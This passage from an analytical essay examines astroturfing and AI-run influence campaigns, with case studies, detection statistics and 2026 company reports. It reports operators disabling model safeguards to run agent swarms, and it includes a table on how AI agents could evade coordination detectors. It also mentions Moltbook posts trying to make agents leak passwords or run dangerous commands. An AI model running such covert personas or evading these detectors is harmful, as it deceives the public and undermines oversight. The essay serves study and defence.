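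Whether announcing a plan would defeat it is, on its own, a poor guide to whether the plan is just. Police would defeat a raid on the mafia by announcing its date, but the raid may still be just, and they can publicly defend a general policy of making surprise raids under proper checks. A despot may be powerful enough to announce cruel plans and still carry them out. Kant intended his publicity test only to rule principles out, so passing it doesn't show that a principle is right.

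A more useful test is whether the people on the receiving end could accept the general policy if they knew about it. A town could sensibly allow pseudonyms because tenants may want to complain about a landlord's blower. Residents seem to have little reason to accept a policy under which any account might be one of fifty that a company had made up.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick would not have accepted publicity as a limit on what can be right, because he argued that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly or even recommend. For instance, if everyone thought lying was acceptable when it did good, people might become less reluctant to lie in general, so the exceptions might do good only as long as few people knew of them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend him in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, and Eggleston argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* (2013)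 that the usual arguments for requiring publicity fail. Brad Hooker replies in *Publicity in morality* by defending the view that moral rules have to be suitable for public acceptance.

Even if Sidgwick is right, the town can't turn his argument into a rule. The moderators couldn't post a rule allowing people to deceive the forum when it is for the best, and by his own reasoning they shouldn't. Such a rule would also leave the decision to whoever felt most certain. Condorcet rightly opposed slavery but still misjudged how long enslaved people should wait for their freedom.

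### What clean means leave out

An honest process can produce a bad norm. Fifty residents could meet openly, sign their names and persuade their town to shun a family for its religion. Their campaign would be vicious even though it involved no invented people and perhaps no false statements. Defenders of slavery also published many works under their own names.

A process for changing norms can fail unnoticed when nobody complains. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines pure proceduralism, the view that a change counts as progress solely because the right procedure produced it, and uses Kitcher's account as a test case. If all the women in a society accept that education isn't for them, no one raises the matter, and the ideal conversation that Kitcher's account relies on never starts.

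Kitcher sees the danger and says that societies should periodically review such restrictions even without a complaint. The paper argues that a pure proceduralist has no grounds for this duty, because if nothing outside the procedure makes the restriction wrong, there is nothing to correct until someone objects. Kitcher can either accept that conclusion or appeal to a standard beyond the procedure, such as the harm the restriction does. The second option seems better, because the women's loss would be real whether or not they had learned to resent it. Animals and future generations also need someone to consider their interests without waiting for them to object.

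So the town has to judge the campaign and the norm separately, and it will sometimes reach different verdicts. If residents discover the company's personas after turning against petrol blowers, they don't have to bring the blowers back. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* points out that a tainted origin doesn't by itself discredit a moral view, since people may find that they would have come to it anyway. A resident who changed her mind after listening to the noise herself can keep her view, but one who changed his because fifty neighbours seemed to agree no longer has that reason and should reconsider the question.

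## How were astroturfing campaigns told apart from real movements?

A resident who turned against petrol blowers because fifty neighbours seemed to agree can reconsider only if he learns that a company invented those neighbours. Investigators have exposed such campaigns before. Odd patterns in the messages often made people suspicious, but investigators needed other evidence to show who was behind them, such as seized computers, company documents or a reply from someone whose name was on a letter.

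### Millions of comments about net neutrality

Net neutrality rules stopped internet providers in the United States from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the providers, received more than 22 million public comments on its proposal to repeal the rules. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General*.

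Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired marketing firms to find people who would support repeal. According to Law & Crime, the firms were supposed to do most of this work on websites that offered rewards for personal details, such as discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products. Visitors would see an invitation to join the campaign beside the offer. Instead, the firms copied names and addresses they already had and reported that these people had agreed. One firm used data that thieves had stolen and posted online. One comment used the name of a man who had been dead for seven years.

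The organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so she did not find that they had broken New York law. She did criticise the organisers for ignoring warning signs. Three marketing firms paid $4.4 million in settlements. So a company can fund a fake movement without intending to if it pays for public support in bulk and doesn't check where it comes from.

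On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments in favour of net neutrality, and the Attorney General's office couldn't identify who had sent another 1.6 million. That makes about 9.3 million fake comments for the rules and 8.5 million against. Anyone who excused the fakes on the side they agreed with would have excused about half of them. The totals were also useless as a measure of support, since one teenager submitted nearly as many comments as an industry campaign that cost $4.2 million.

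Fake signatures and comments can hurt the cause they are meant to help. Real supporters lost the most in the FCC case, as they had with the Chartists' petition. The data scientist Jeff Kao complained on HackerNoon (2017) that the FCC was using irregularities in the record as a reason to disregard public opinion.

Kao had found one of the largest fake campaigns from its text alone. He removed exact duplicates, which left just under three million comments, and then used software to group them by meaning. One group contained 1.3 million comments for repeal, almost all worded differently but built on one template. A program had swapped in synonyms, so that "a free-market policy" in one comment became "a hands-off framework" in another. Quartz explains that about 20 slots with three options each give 3²⁰, or some 3.5 billion, different comments. The Benton Institute's *Millions of comments sent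 to FCC through bulk system* describes waves of comments in which other senders had carelessly left the placeholder "{STATE}" where the supposed commenter's home state should have been.

Shared wording doesn't prove that a comment is fake. Kao found more than 17 million duplicates or near-duplicates, but Fortune (2017) notes that many came from legitimate campaigns that gave real people a text to send. Someone who signs a form letter may care as much as someone who writes her own. Kao estimated that over 99% of individually worded comments supported net neutrality. This is good evidence about the views of people motivated enough to write their own comments, but not about those of the whole public.

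A comment's text is also weak evidence of who sent it. ABA Journal's *What is the FCC going to do about millions of bot comments* reports Kao's view that the vast majority of fake comments opposed net neutrality. But the Attorney General, who had companies' internal documents, later counted slightly more fakes in favour of it than against. Kao and his colleagues also emailed the supposed commenters to ask whether they had sent the comments, a more direct check that he describes in a later HackerNoon post.

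### The South Korean intelligence service on Twitter

In December 2012, less than ten days before South Korea's presidential election, an opposition congressman found an agent of the National Intelligence Service (NIS) in an office away from its headquarters. He called the police, and the agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted over 180 files. Prosecutors still recovered emails listing Twitter accounts, their passwords and the agents who ran them. NIS staff had been posing as ordinary citizens to support Park Geun-hye, the ruling party's candidate, so the state was paying for the campaign. Prosecutors put the total at more than 1.2 million messages, according to Techdirt's *South Korean Spy Agency Allegedly Tried To Influence Presidential Vote* (2013).

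The court published a list of 1,008 account names, which gave Keller, Schoch and colleagues a rare chance to study a campaign whose accounts had already been identified (*Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, 2019). They compared these accounts with ordinary Korean users in a 10% sample of tweets. Ordinary users posted most in the evening and at weekends, while the NIS accounts posted mostly during office hours. After the congressman's discovery, the NIS accounts went quiet just as everyone else was talking more about the election.

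The agents also repeated one another. The sample contained about 100,000 tweets that were not retweets, and about 45,000 of these had the same text as a tweet from another NIS account. More than half of the matches were posted in the same second. Court records show that agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained. Their supervisors apparently gave them no reason to make each persona believable, which helps explain the carelessness.

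Keller and colleagues point out that the campaign could deceive people even if its tweets were true, because the deception was about whether ordinary people independently supported its message.

As in the net neutrality case, the manipulation may have come from more than one side. The Diplomat's *Social Media Manipulation of Public Opinion in Korean Elections* (2018) describes reports by a Korean broadcaster that both main parties had manipulated online opinion in 2012. The evidence against the NIS is much stronger than these news reports because it includes the agents' own emails.

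### 20,000 emails about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, considered rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The board gets fewer than ten comments on most agenda items, but it got more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

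The emails came through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for grassroots advocacy, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not answer questions about who had paid for it. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This connection is a reason to ask whether the gas company paid for the campaign, but it is not evidence that it did.

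The regulator's staff grew suspicious of the wording and of the technical data attached to the emails, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Another message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent the emails and three knew nothing about them.

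Those three replies suggest that at least some of the emails were fraudulent, but not how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The five probably weren't random, since someone who discovers a forged letter in her name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers clicking a button. The agency said it couldn't draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

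It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive denies using it in this campaign and says the company contacted more than half a million people from its database. In *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026), the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts the denial and calls for an investigation. The legislator behind a bill on AI and public comments nevertheless described all 20,000 emails as generated by AI, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1159* (2026).

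No one can be sure that the emails decided the vote, though people inside the agency thought they had almost certainly influenced it. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that board members gave other reasons, including the cost to property owners and the strain on the electric grid. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and almost 40 local governments and many people at the meeting opposed the rules. A single campaign can include sincere opponents, people who barely read what they were sending and people who never sent anything, so it may be a mistake to label the emails as a group real or fake.

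### How researchers detect coordination

Keller and colleagues looked for astroturfing by comparing accounts with each other, rather than checking each one for signs of automation. Bot detection is a poor way to find astroturfing because many astroturfers are human and many bots have nothing to do with a campaign. They linked two accounts if both had posted the same text within a minute of each other more than once, or if both had retweeted the same message within a minute of each other. They also looked for accounts that mostly retweeted known accounts of South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS).

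Repeated matches are suspicious because they rarely happen by chance. Suppose two residents each share the same ten posts at random times during a sixteen-hour day. The chance that they share a particular post within a minute of each other is about 1 in 480, and the chance that they do so for at least three of the ten is about 1 in a million. But if a campaign alerts both residents to each post and they share it immediately, they will share nearly every post within a minute of each other.

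With these methods, Keller and colleagues found more than 800 further suspected NIS accounts. Fewer than 10% of them were still active when the researchers checked later, compared with 40% of ordinary accounts, which fits an agency hurriedly closing its accounts. The method relied heavily on the court's list, because other clusters turned out to be bots posting about unrelated subjects or people asking new users to follow them. Without the list, the researchers would have found coordination but been much less able to tell which of it came from the NIS.

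Keller and colleagues also warn against counting everyone who spreads a campaign's messages as part of it. If the NIS persuaded a real citizen and she retweeted its posts, she would be wrongly counted as an agent. Counting people the campaign had persuaded as its agents would make it look larger and less influential than it was.

The main signals all have innocent explanations, and AI agents can hide some of them better than NIS staff did:

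| Signal | What NIS staff did | Why real activists might do it | What AI agents could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-simultaneous posting | Sent identical tweets in the same second | A meeting or an alert prompts everyone at once | Post at varied times |
| Shared text | Pasted one message into many accounts | Supporters copy from a leaflet | Reword the message for each persona |
| Shared targets | Passed on the same messages from other users | Supporters follow the same leaders | Mix in posts on unrelated subjects |

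Schneier on Security (2021) says the fake net neutrality comments were discovered because they were crude. Disguising a campaign used to involve larger trade-offs. Keller and colleagues note that rewording messages takes staff time, spreading them out means sending fewer in a given period, and chatting about other things can bury the message. A language model can reword messages with almost no staff time. It can also generate idle chat easily, though a persona that posts mostly about other topics still has less room for the campaign's message.

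Shared targets are probably the hardest to hide, because a campaign eventually has to push towards its aim. A detector could also look for shared meaning, as Kao did, since fifty posts can make the same point in different words. But fifty residents who are tired of the noise will also make the same point, so the more a detector relies on shared meaning, the more likely it is to mistake ordinary agreement for coordination. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real movements. They therefore recommend detection as a way to make campaigns more expensive and riskier, and don't expect it to stop them all.

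### When most flags are wrong

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 500 are fake. If its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts, it will flag 475 fake accounts and 995 real ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 475 | 25 | 500 |
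| Real accounts | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| All accounts | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

About two in three flags are wrong. The detector catches nearly all of the fakes, but real accounts are so much more common that the 1% it flags by mistake outnumber them. For even half the flags to be right, it would have to flag fewer than 1 in 200 real accounts. If it still flagged 1% of real accounts but caught only half of the fakes because AI varied their text, four in five flags would be wrong.

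The result depends on how common fakes are. On the leaf-blower forum, where the company runs 50 of the 200 accounts, the same detector would flag about 48 personas and one or two residents. But the moderators don't know how many personas there are. If they assume that a quarter of the accounts are fake when none are, every account they remove will belong to a resident.

The mistakes are also unlikely to be spread evenly among real users. Suppose 5,000 of the real accounts on the large platform belong to organised activists, who often post together and share text. The detector could flag 500 of them and 495 of the other 94,500 real users. Its overall error rate would still be 1%, but activists would be about 19 times as likely as other real users to be wrongly flagged.

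Running a second check on the flagged accounts helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, a second detector would flag 451 of the remaining fakes and only about ten real people. But if it also looked for shared text and timing, it might flag the same activists again. If it flagged half of them, more than a third of the final flags would still be wrong. Asking people whether they sent a message is a better second check because it doesn't depend on how the message looks, but it can reveal very little when people don't answer, as with the five replies in California.

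### The platforms' rule and its critics

Platforms prohibit what Facebook named "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". In 2018 Nathaniel Gleicher, then the company's head of cybersecurity policy, described it as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Coordination alone doesn't break the rule, so the residents who organise openly in Case A don't violate it. The company in Case B does, even if everything its personas post is true. The residents who send labelled agents in Case D may coordinate, but they don't mislead anyone about who is speaking.

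Facebook says it enforces the rule based on behaviour, not content. Schroeder and colleagues favour this approach too, because a platform that checks whether accounts are authentic and independent doesn't have to decide who is right. The approach also fits the net neutrality case, where the same rule would have covered the fakes on both sides.

In a 2020 article for Slate, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected that the term is vague and that outsiders can't tell where platforms draw the line. Real movements also coordinate, and many of their members use pseudonyms or keep their plans quiet. In June 2020, for example, TikTok users and fans of Korean pop music reserved tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't intend to attend. They worked together and misled the organisers, but they were real people acting on their own views.

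The rule has also caught activists who had done nothing deceptive. In July 2018 Facebook removed a page called "Resisters", which it had linked to inauthentic accounts, along with the page's event for a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington. Several legitimate groups were co-hosting the event, and local activists objected that it was theirs and that the people planning to come were real. Facebook replied that inauthentic accounts ran the page that had created the event, which could also be true. Facebook had good reason to remove a fake organiser, but it would have harmed the real hosts less by leaving the event up under their control.

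Facebook later tied the rule more closely to operations in which fake accounts play a central part. This is an improvement because it protects people who merely plan together. But someone still has to decide which accounts are fake, and the company usually has evidence that the accused and the public can't see. It has a fair reason to keep some of this secret, since fully describing its methods would help the next campaign evade detection.

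Government agencies face the same difficulty. When California's legislature considered barring AI systems from counting as members of the public, Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that officials would have no clear criteria for telling which comments came from people. It noted that real campaigns also send comments in bulk and people may speak at local meetings under an alias. The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI to help with their own comments but bans knowingly using it to pretend that a person contacted an agency. That makes the offence clearer, but officials still have to find out whether the person exists and sent the comment.

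One way to do this without exposing people like Harriet Jacobs is to verify them privately and let them speak under another name. Planning Magazine quotes a planning researcher who suggests something similar for public comments. Schroeder and colleagues also support verified but anonymous posting, but warn that millions of people online have no identity documents and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. They want platforms that flag an account for this kind of coordination to disclose it promptly and give the owner a way to correct a mistake. If two flags in three could be wrong, the platform should hear from the owner before it removes the account.

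## How far have bots and AI agents moved opinion in practice?

Finding the accounts behind a campaign doesn't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. Suppose the forum's moderators prove that the blower company ran fifty personas. They can count the personas' posts and the replies. But to know how the posts affected opinion, they would need to know who read them, what those people thought beforehand, and what they would think now if the company had never posted. Researchers who study social media have usually had little data beyond counts of posts and replies.

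### Early estimates of bot influence

For several years, the number of bots and their posts was enough to cause alarm. In *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, Bessi and Ferrara (2016) estimated that about 400,000 bots had posted 3.8 million tweets about the election, roughly a fifth of the total they collected. A fifth of the tweets does not mean a fifth of the influence, because a bot whose only followers are other bots adds as much to the total as one that thousands of undecided voters read. Commentators still cite volume. For example, The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) repeats an estimate that bot-driven amplification makes up about 25% of activity on Twitter, now X.

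Other researchers doubted the counts themselves. Many studies relied on Botometer, a tool that scores how bot-like an account looks. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested it in 2020 on accounts they already knew to be human or automated, it mislabelled many people as bots and missed many real bots. Gallwitz and Kreil argued that such mistakes accounted for much of what the field had reported. Botometer's developers defended the tool but warned researchers against relying on a fixed cut-off score.

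Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) gave another reason to doubt that bots mattered much. They tracked about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that false ones spread faster and farther than true ones. This gap remained when they removed the accounts that a detector classed as bots, so people's choices about what to share seem to explain most of the gap.

### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

Before the 2016 election, a Russian company called the Internet Research Agency paid staff to pose as Americans on social media. Twitter later identified many of the accounts, so researchers didn't need a bot detector to find them. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) looked for posts from these accounts in the feeds of nearly 1,500 American users who had answered surveys more than once during the campaign. This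 let the researchers test whether users with more of these posts in their feeds changed their views more than other users did.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. One reason may be that the posts reached few people who were open to persuasion. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and it was heaviest among people who already identified strongly as Republicans. The average feed also contained far more posts from news outlets and politicians than from the Russian accounts.

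This is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung large numbers of voters. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of heavy exposure, because 1% of 1,500 people is only 15. If constant contact with the personas had radicalised two or three of them, the study could hardly have distinguished that from chance.

The survey could also have missed small effects. If we split 1,500 people into two equal groups and compare their turnout, a gap of up to about five percentage points can easily arise by chance. Following the same people over time narrows that margin, but probably not enough to detect an effect that could decide a close election. Donald Trump's 2016 victory depended on fewer than 80,000 votes across three states, less than 1% of the votes cast there. The survey can't rule out an effect that small, though nothing in its results suggests there was one.

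Eady and colleagues knew which posts could have appeared in people's feeds, but not which ones they read. They studied only Twitter, though the agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram. They measured people's own attitudes, whereas a social norm depends on what people think others would disapprove of. They suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

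### Campaigns that agents ran in 2026

People ran the Russian accounts, but ten years later *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times investigation (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), described campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage. The operators downloaded Chinese open-source models, switched off the safeguards in most cases, and deployed hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated their messages. US officials and researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups, and two other campaigns to private companies in Israel.

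Operators have now combined many of the parts of an AI swarm, which was largely a forecast a year earlier. But the investigators called the campaigns crude, and it is hard to say what the campaigns achieved.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes, criticised the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians. They had nearly 80,000 followers, according to Frenkel and colleagues. This is probably the network described in Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), which had 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, with about 79,400 Instagram followers in total, or some 2,600 per Instagram account. The fake personas included students and graphic designers in San Diego and Atlanta. Follower counts don't measure what people believed before or after, and some followers may have scrolled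 past the posts, agreed with them already or been fake themselves.

IntelEye, one of the Israeli companies, disputes that it ran an influence campaign. A US official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts. The accounts responded to discussions of the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, says it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), he said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments weren't very successful at boosting engagement. He has a reason to play down the effect, but if his figures are right, the number of accounts bought would overstate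 the size of the operation about tenfold.

Posting on both sides also makes an effect harder to detect. If the comments hardened the views of Netanyahu's supporters and opponents equally, average opinion would not change, and a study that measured only the average would miss the effect.

It is unclear how common agent-run campaigns are. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop*, which uses the company's own data, reports that Russian and Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their posting during 2024–2026. Their operators were mostly repurposing old accounts, and few seemed to be using agents to open new ones. The company could count only the accounts it had identified, so it would have missed any persona convincing enough to pass as a real person. Even so, if making text easier to generate led directly to much more propaganda, we would expect posting to have increased.

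### What AI companies saw

AI companies can sometimes see a campaign's plans and drafts, because its operators leave them in conversations with a model. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that hid behind invented journalists and a front organisation. OpenAI scores the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI gave these two a 5 and a 4.

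The campaign that scored 5 used a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. A Russian group seems to have controlled it through an invented director called Mia Clark. The campaign mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. During protests in Bolivia, the group also released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz, which the government denied.

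AI seems to have played a fairly small part in this success. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using its models to create campaign content. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) adds that much of what the center published was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. This was the first campaign OpenAI disrupted that it rated a 5, and it owed more to sincere people whose real employer was hidden than to large numbers of fake personas.

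The campaign that scored 4 came from Iran. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. Many of the articles drew few comments or shares.

An official denial shows that a story spread far enough to worry someone in government, but not how many people believed it. Some may first have heard the story from the denial. The operators' own claims of success aren't much better evidence, because people reporting to their bosses have a reason to exaggerate. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the Russians were using the chatbot to update their bosses.

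Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that used its model Claude. Anthropic rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Content in Category 1 stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider spread. Five of the nine show how loosely spread is related to output:

| Operation | Some of what it produced | Category |
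|---|---|---|
| Political campaign in Kenya | Batches of exactly 50 tweets | 1 |
| Advertising agency in France | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | A network of about 1,000 fake accounts on X | 2 |
| Fake-news operation in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Daily content for an FM station | 4 |

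The Kenyan operator used a method similar to the blower company's, asking for posts that looked like spontaneous public sentiment. Many of the posts praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic concluded that the campaign failed to reach or influence any real people. Most of the content Anthropic found across the nine operations drew little or no authentic engagement. State radio and television, which already had audiences, had the widest reach.

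A rating in the middle of the scale does not show that an operation reached many people. The Bangladeshi operation received a Category 3 rating because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience.

A low rating can also hide a deeper effect on a few people. An operation aligned with an Iranian opposition group reached only Category 2. Its operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. A message from a trusted friend could influence them more than thousands of articles on websites that hardly anyone visits.

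These reports also depend on what the companies can see. Anthropic loses sight of an operation once it goes live, so it relies on outside research to learn what happened next. If it bans an operator early, the campaign has no chance to build an audience, and the lack of engagement partly reflects the ban. When an operator runs an open model on private hardware, as the operators in the Times investigation could, no AI company can monitor its use.

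### Does more output mean more influence?

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (Lawfare, 2026), DiResta writes that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

One reason for the difference is that people have limited time to read. Suppose a campaign writes 1% of the posts on a platform, then increases its output tenfold while everyone else posts at the same rate. If the platform showed people posts at random, the campaign's share of what they saw would rise from 1% to about 9%. But most platforms favour posts that people have already responded to, so if nobody responds to the campaign's posts, writing ten times as many may gain it almost nothing.

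The best evidence that AI improves propaganda production comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), which studied a Russia-linked propaganda site before and after it adopted AI tools. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects, and a survey experiment found its articles about as persuasive as before. Participants read the articles because researchers asked them to, so the experiment does not show whether people would come across them on their own.

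DiResta's distinction needs some care when a campaign tries to change a norm, because a crowd of apparent supporters can have an effect even if every post is dull. But readers have to encounter many of those supporters in one place. Fifty personas can achieve that far more easily on a town forum with 200 accounts than on X.

The 2026 reports also show how much people still decided. The Kenyan operator had settled the messages before using Claude to produce posts in volume and make them sound natural. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a program that requested headlines in batches of fifteen, and the process then needed little supervision. Even in the campaigns that agents ran from start to finish, people had chosen the models and started the agents. These cases show what people can do with agents, but they provide very little evidence of what agents would promote if nobody told them what to promote.

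### What agents do on Moltbook

In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the company 10a Labs analysed 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, over 17 days in January and February 2026. Among posts with more than 50 comments, the most common topic was how agents keep their memory between sessions. Others included complaints about the site's scoring system, the safety of shared code, and reflections on working while humans sleep. Posts about philosophy and identity drew unusually high engagement compared with technical ones.

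A language model classed 18.28% of all posts as harmful. About 70% of those were in the "manipulative" category, which covered tactics such as appeals to fear, false authority and demands for obedience. Human reviewers disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may be too broad. Without it, the harmful share falls to 5.4%. About 1.5% of all posts were explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords or get other agents to run dangerous commands.

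A few actors could dominate the site for short periods. Two spam campaigns posted in bursts that peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute, more than 500 times the average rate. Anyone who counted posts to measure what agents cared about would have given those few minutes far too much weight.

It is also hard to tell which posts came from agents. Moltbook requires accounts to pass a test before posting, but people can get round it and post through an agent's account. 10a Labs cites an analysis estimating that most active accounts may involve human influence. The analysis also attributes the site's most striking trends, including new religions and hostility towards humans, to human direction.

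Even when an agent writes its own posts, a person has usually written the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules. Suppose an agent argues that agents deserve privacy from their owners. Its owner may have typed the post herself, or written "values privacy above all" in its configuration file. The underlying model may tend toward that view because of its training, or the agent may have picked it up from other agents on the site. The post could look identical in all four cases, but only the last would be evidence of a norm spreading among agents.

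To separate the effect of an agent's configuration file from the effect of other agents' posts, researchers would have to run the same agent with a different configuration file, and with and without those posts. They can do this in simulated populations but not by reading Moltbook. 10a Labs reasonably argues that the security risks are real whoever wrote the posts, since passwords can be stolen either way, but claims about what agents believe depend on who wrote them. Moltbook's posts also provide almost no evidence about whether agents can change human opinion, because the site's intended participants are agents.

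### Why slow changes in norms are so hard to see

Investigators can now document a campaign's activity in great detail, and researchers have occasionally tested whether it persuaded anyone. Slow changes in norms are much harder to study, partly because norms spread beyond the people who saw the campaign.

Suppose forty residents read the personas' posts and begin to frown at Ben when he uses his blower. Others notice, and within a year the whole town disapproves. A researcher using Eady and colleagues' method would compare residents who had seen the posts with residents who hadn't. She would find equal disapproval in both groups and might conclude that the posts had no effect. Her method would miss more of the effect as the norm spread to people who hadn't seen the posts. Comparing the town with similar towns that the campaign hadn't reached would work better, but a national campaign may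 reach all of them.

Gradual change is also hard to detect in ordinary polls. Suppose a national campaign raises the share of people who disapprove of petrol blowers by half a percentage point a month. In monthly polls of 1,000 people, the difference between any two results has a margin of error of about four points, so no single month's change would stand out. After a year, the total change would be six points, which is large enough to notice, but a noisy summer, cheaper battery models or a news story about fumes could explain it as well as the campaign could.

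Surveys also tend to measure people's own opinions, and less often what they believe their neighbours would think of them. They would not detect a campaign that made Ben stop using his blower for fear of disapproval without changing his mind about it.

The assistants' drift in Case E would be even harder to detect, because the AI companies' reports start from an operator who breaks the rules, and Case E has no such operator and no clear date from which to measure. The evidence so far gives good reason to doubt that bots and agents have rapidly changed large numbers of people's minds. The evidence on influence that takes years is much weaker, since hardly anyone has measured it.

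## May AI agents work covertly for a good norm?

The states and companies behind the covert campaigns of 2026 mostly had aims that few outsiders would defend. But researchers have also used disguised accounts for aims most people share, such as getting men to stop using racial slurs against strangers.

### Rebuking people who abuse others

In 2015 the political scientist Kevin Munger searched Twitter for white men who had directed a racist slur against black people at another user. He selected 242 and sent about four-fifths of them a short message saying that such language hurts real people. The messages came from accounts that he controlled and called bots (Munger 2016, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*). Some bots had a cartoon picture of a white man and a matching name. Others had the same cartoon with darker skin and a name more common among black Americans. Some had at most ten followers,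 and others had 500 to 550, which he had bought.

Only the white bots with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. Over the next week, the men they rebuked used it 0.26 fewer times a day than men who got no message, or about one fewer use every four days. Over a month the difference shrank to 0.11 a day, and after two months Munger could no longer detect it. He estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month, or nearly four fewer uses per man.

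Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, those who heard from a Black bot with few followers used the slur more often in the following week, so the message seems to have backfired. Each group had only about 17 men, however, and the result could easily be due to chance.

Every bot gave the men the same reason to stop, so the reason alone can't explain why one type of bot worked better. The men seem to have responded to disapproval from a white man with an audience, though both he and his audience were fake.

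In *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021), Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues tested a bot that replied to personal attacks in two Reddit communities, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. The team bought it an account with a posting history and gave it a male username. A researcher also posted from the account about octopuses, jazz and other people's homework, so that anyone who checked would think it belonged to a person.

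The bot assembled its replies from prepared phrases. Some expressed disapproval, some appealed to general principles such as respect, and some asked the attacker to consider the other person's feelings. The researchers then compared the 60 days before the reply with the 60 days after it:

| Reply | Attacks per 1,000 comments before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 23 | 17 |
| General principles | 21 | 14 |
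| Empathy | 25 | 20 |
| No reply (comparison group) | 19 | 20 |

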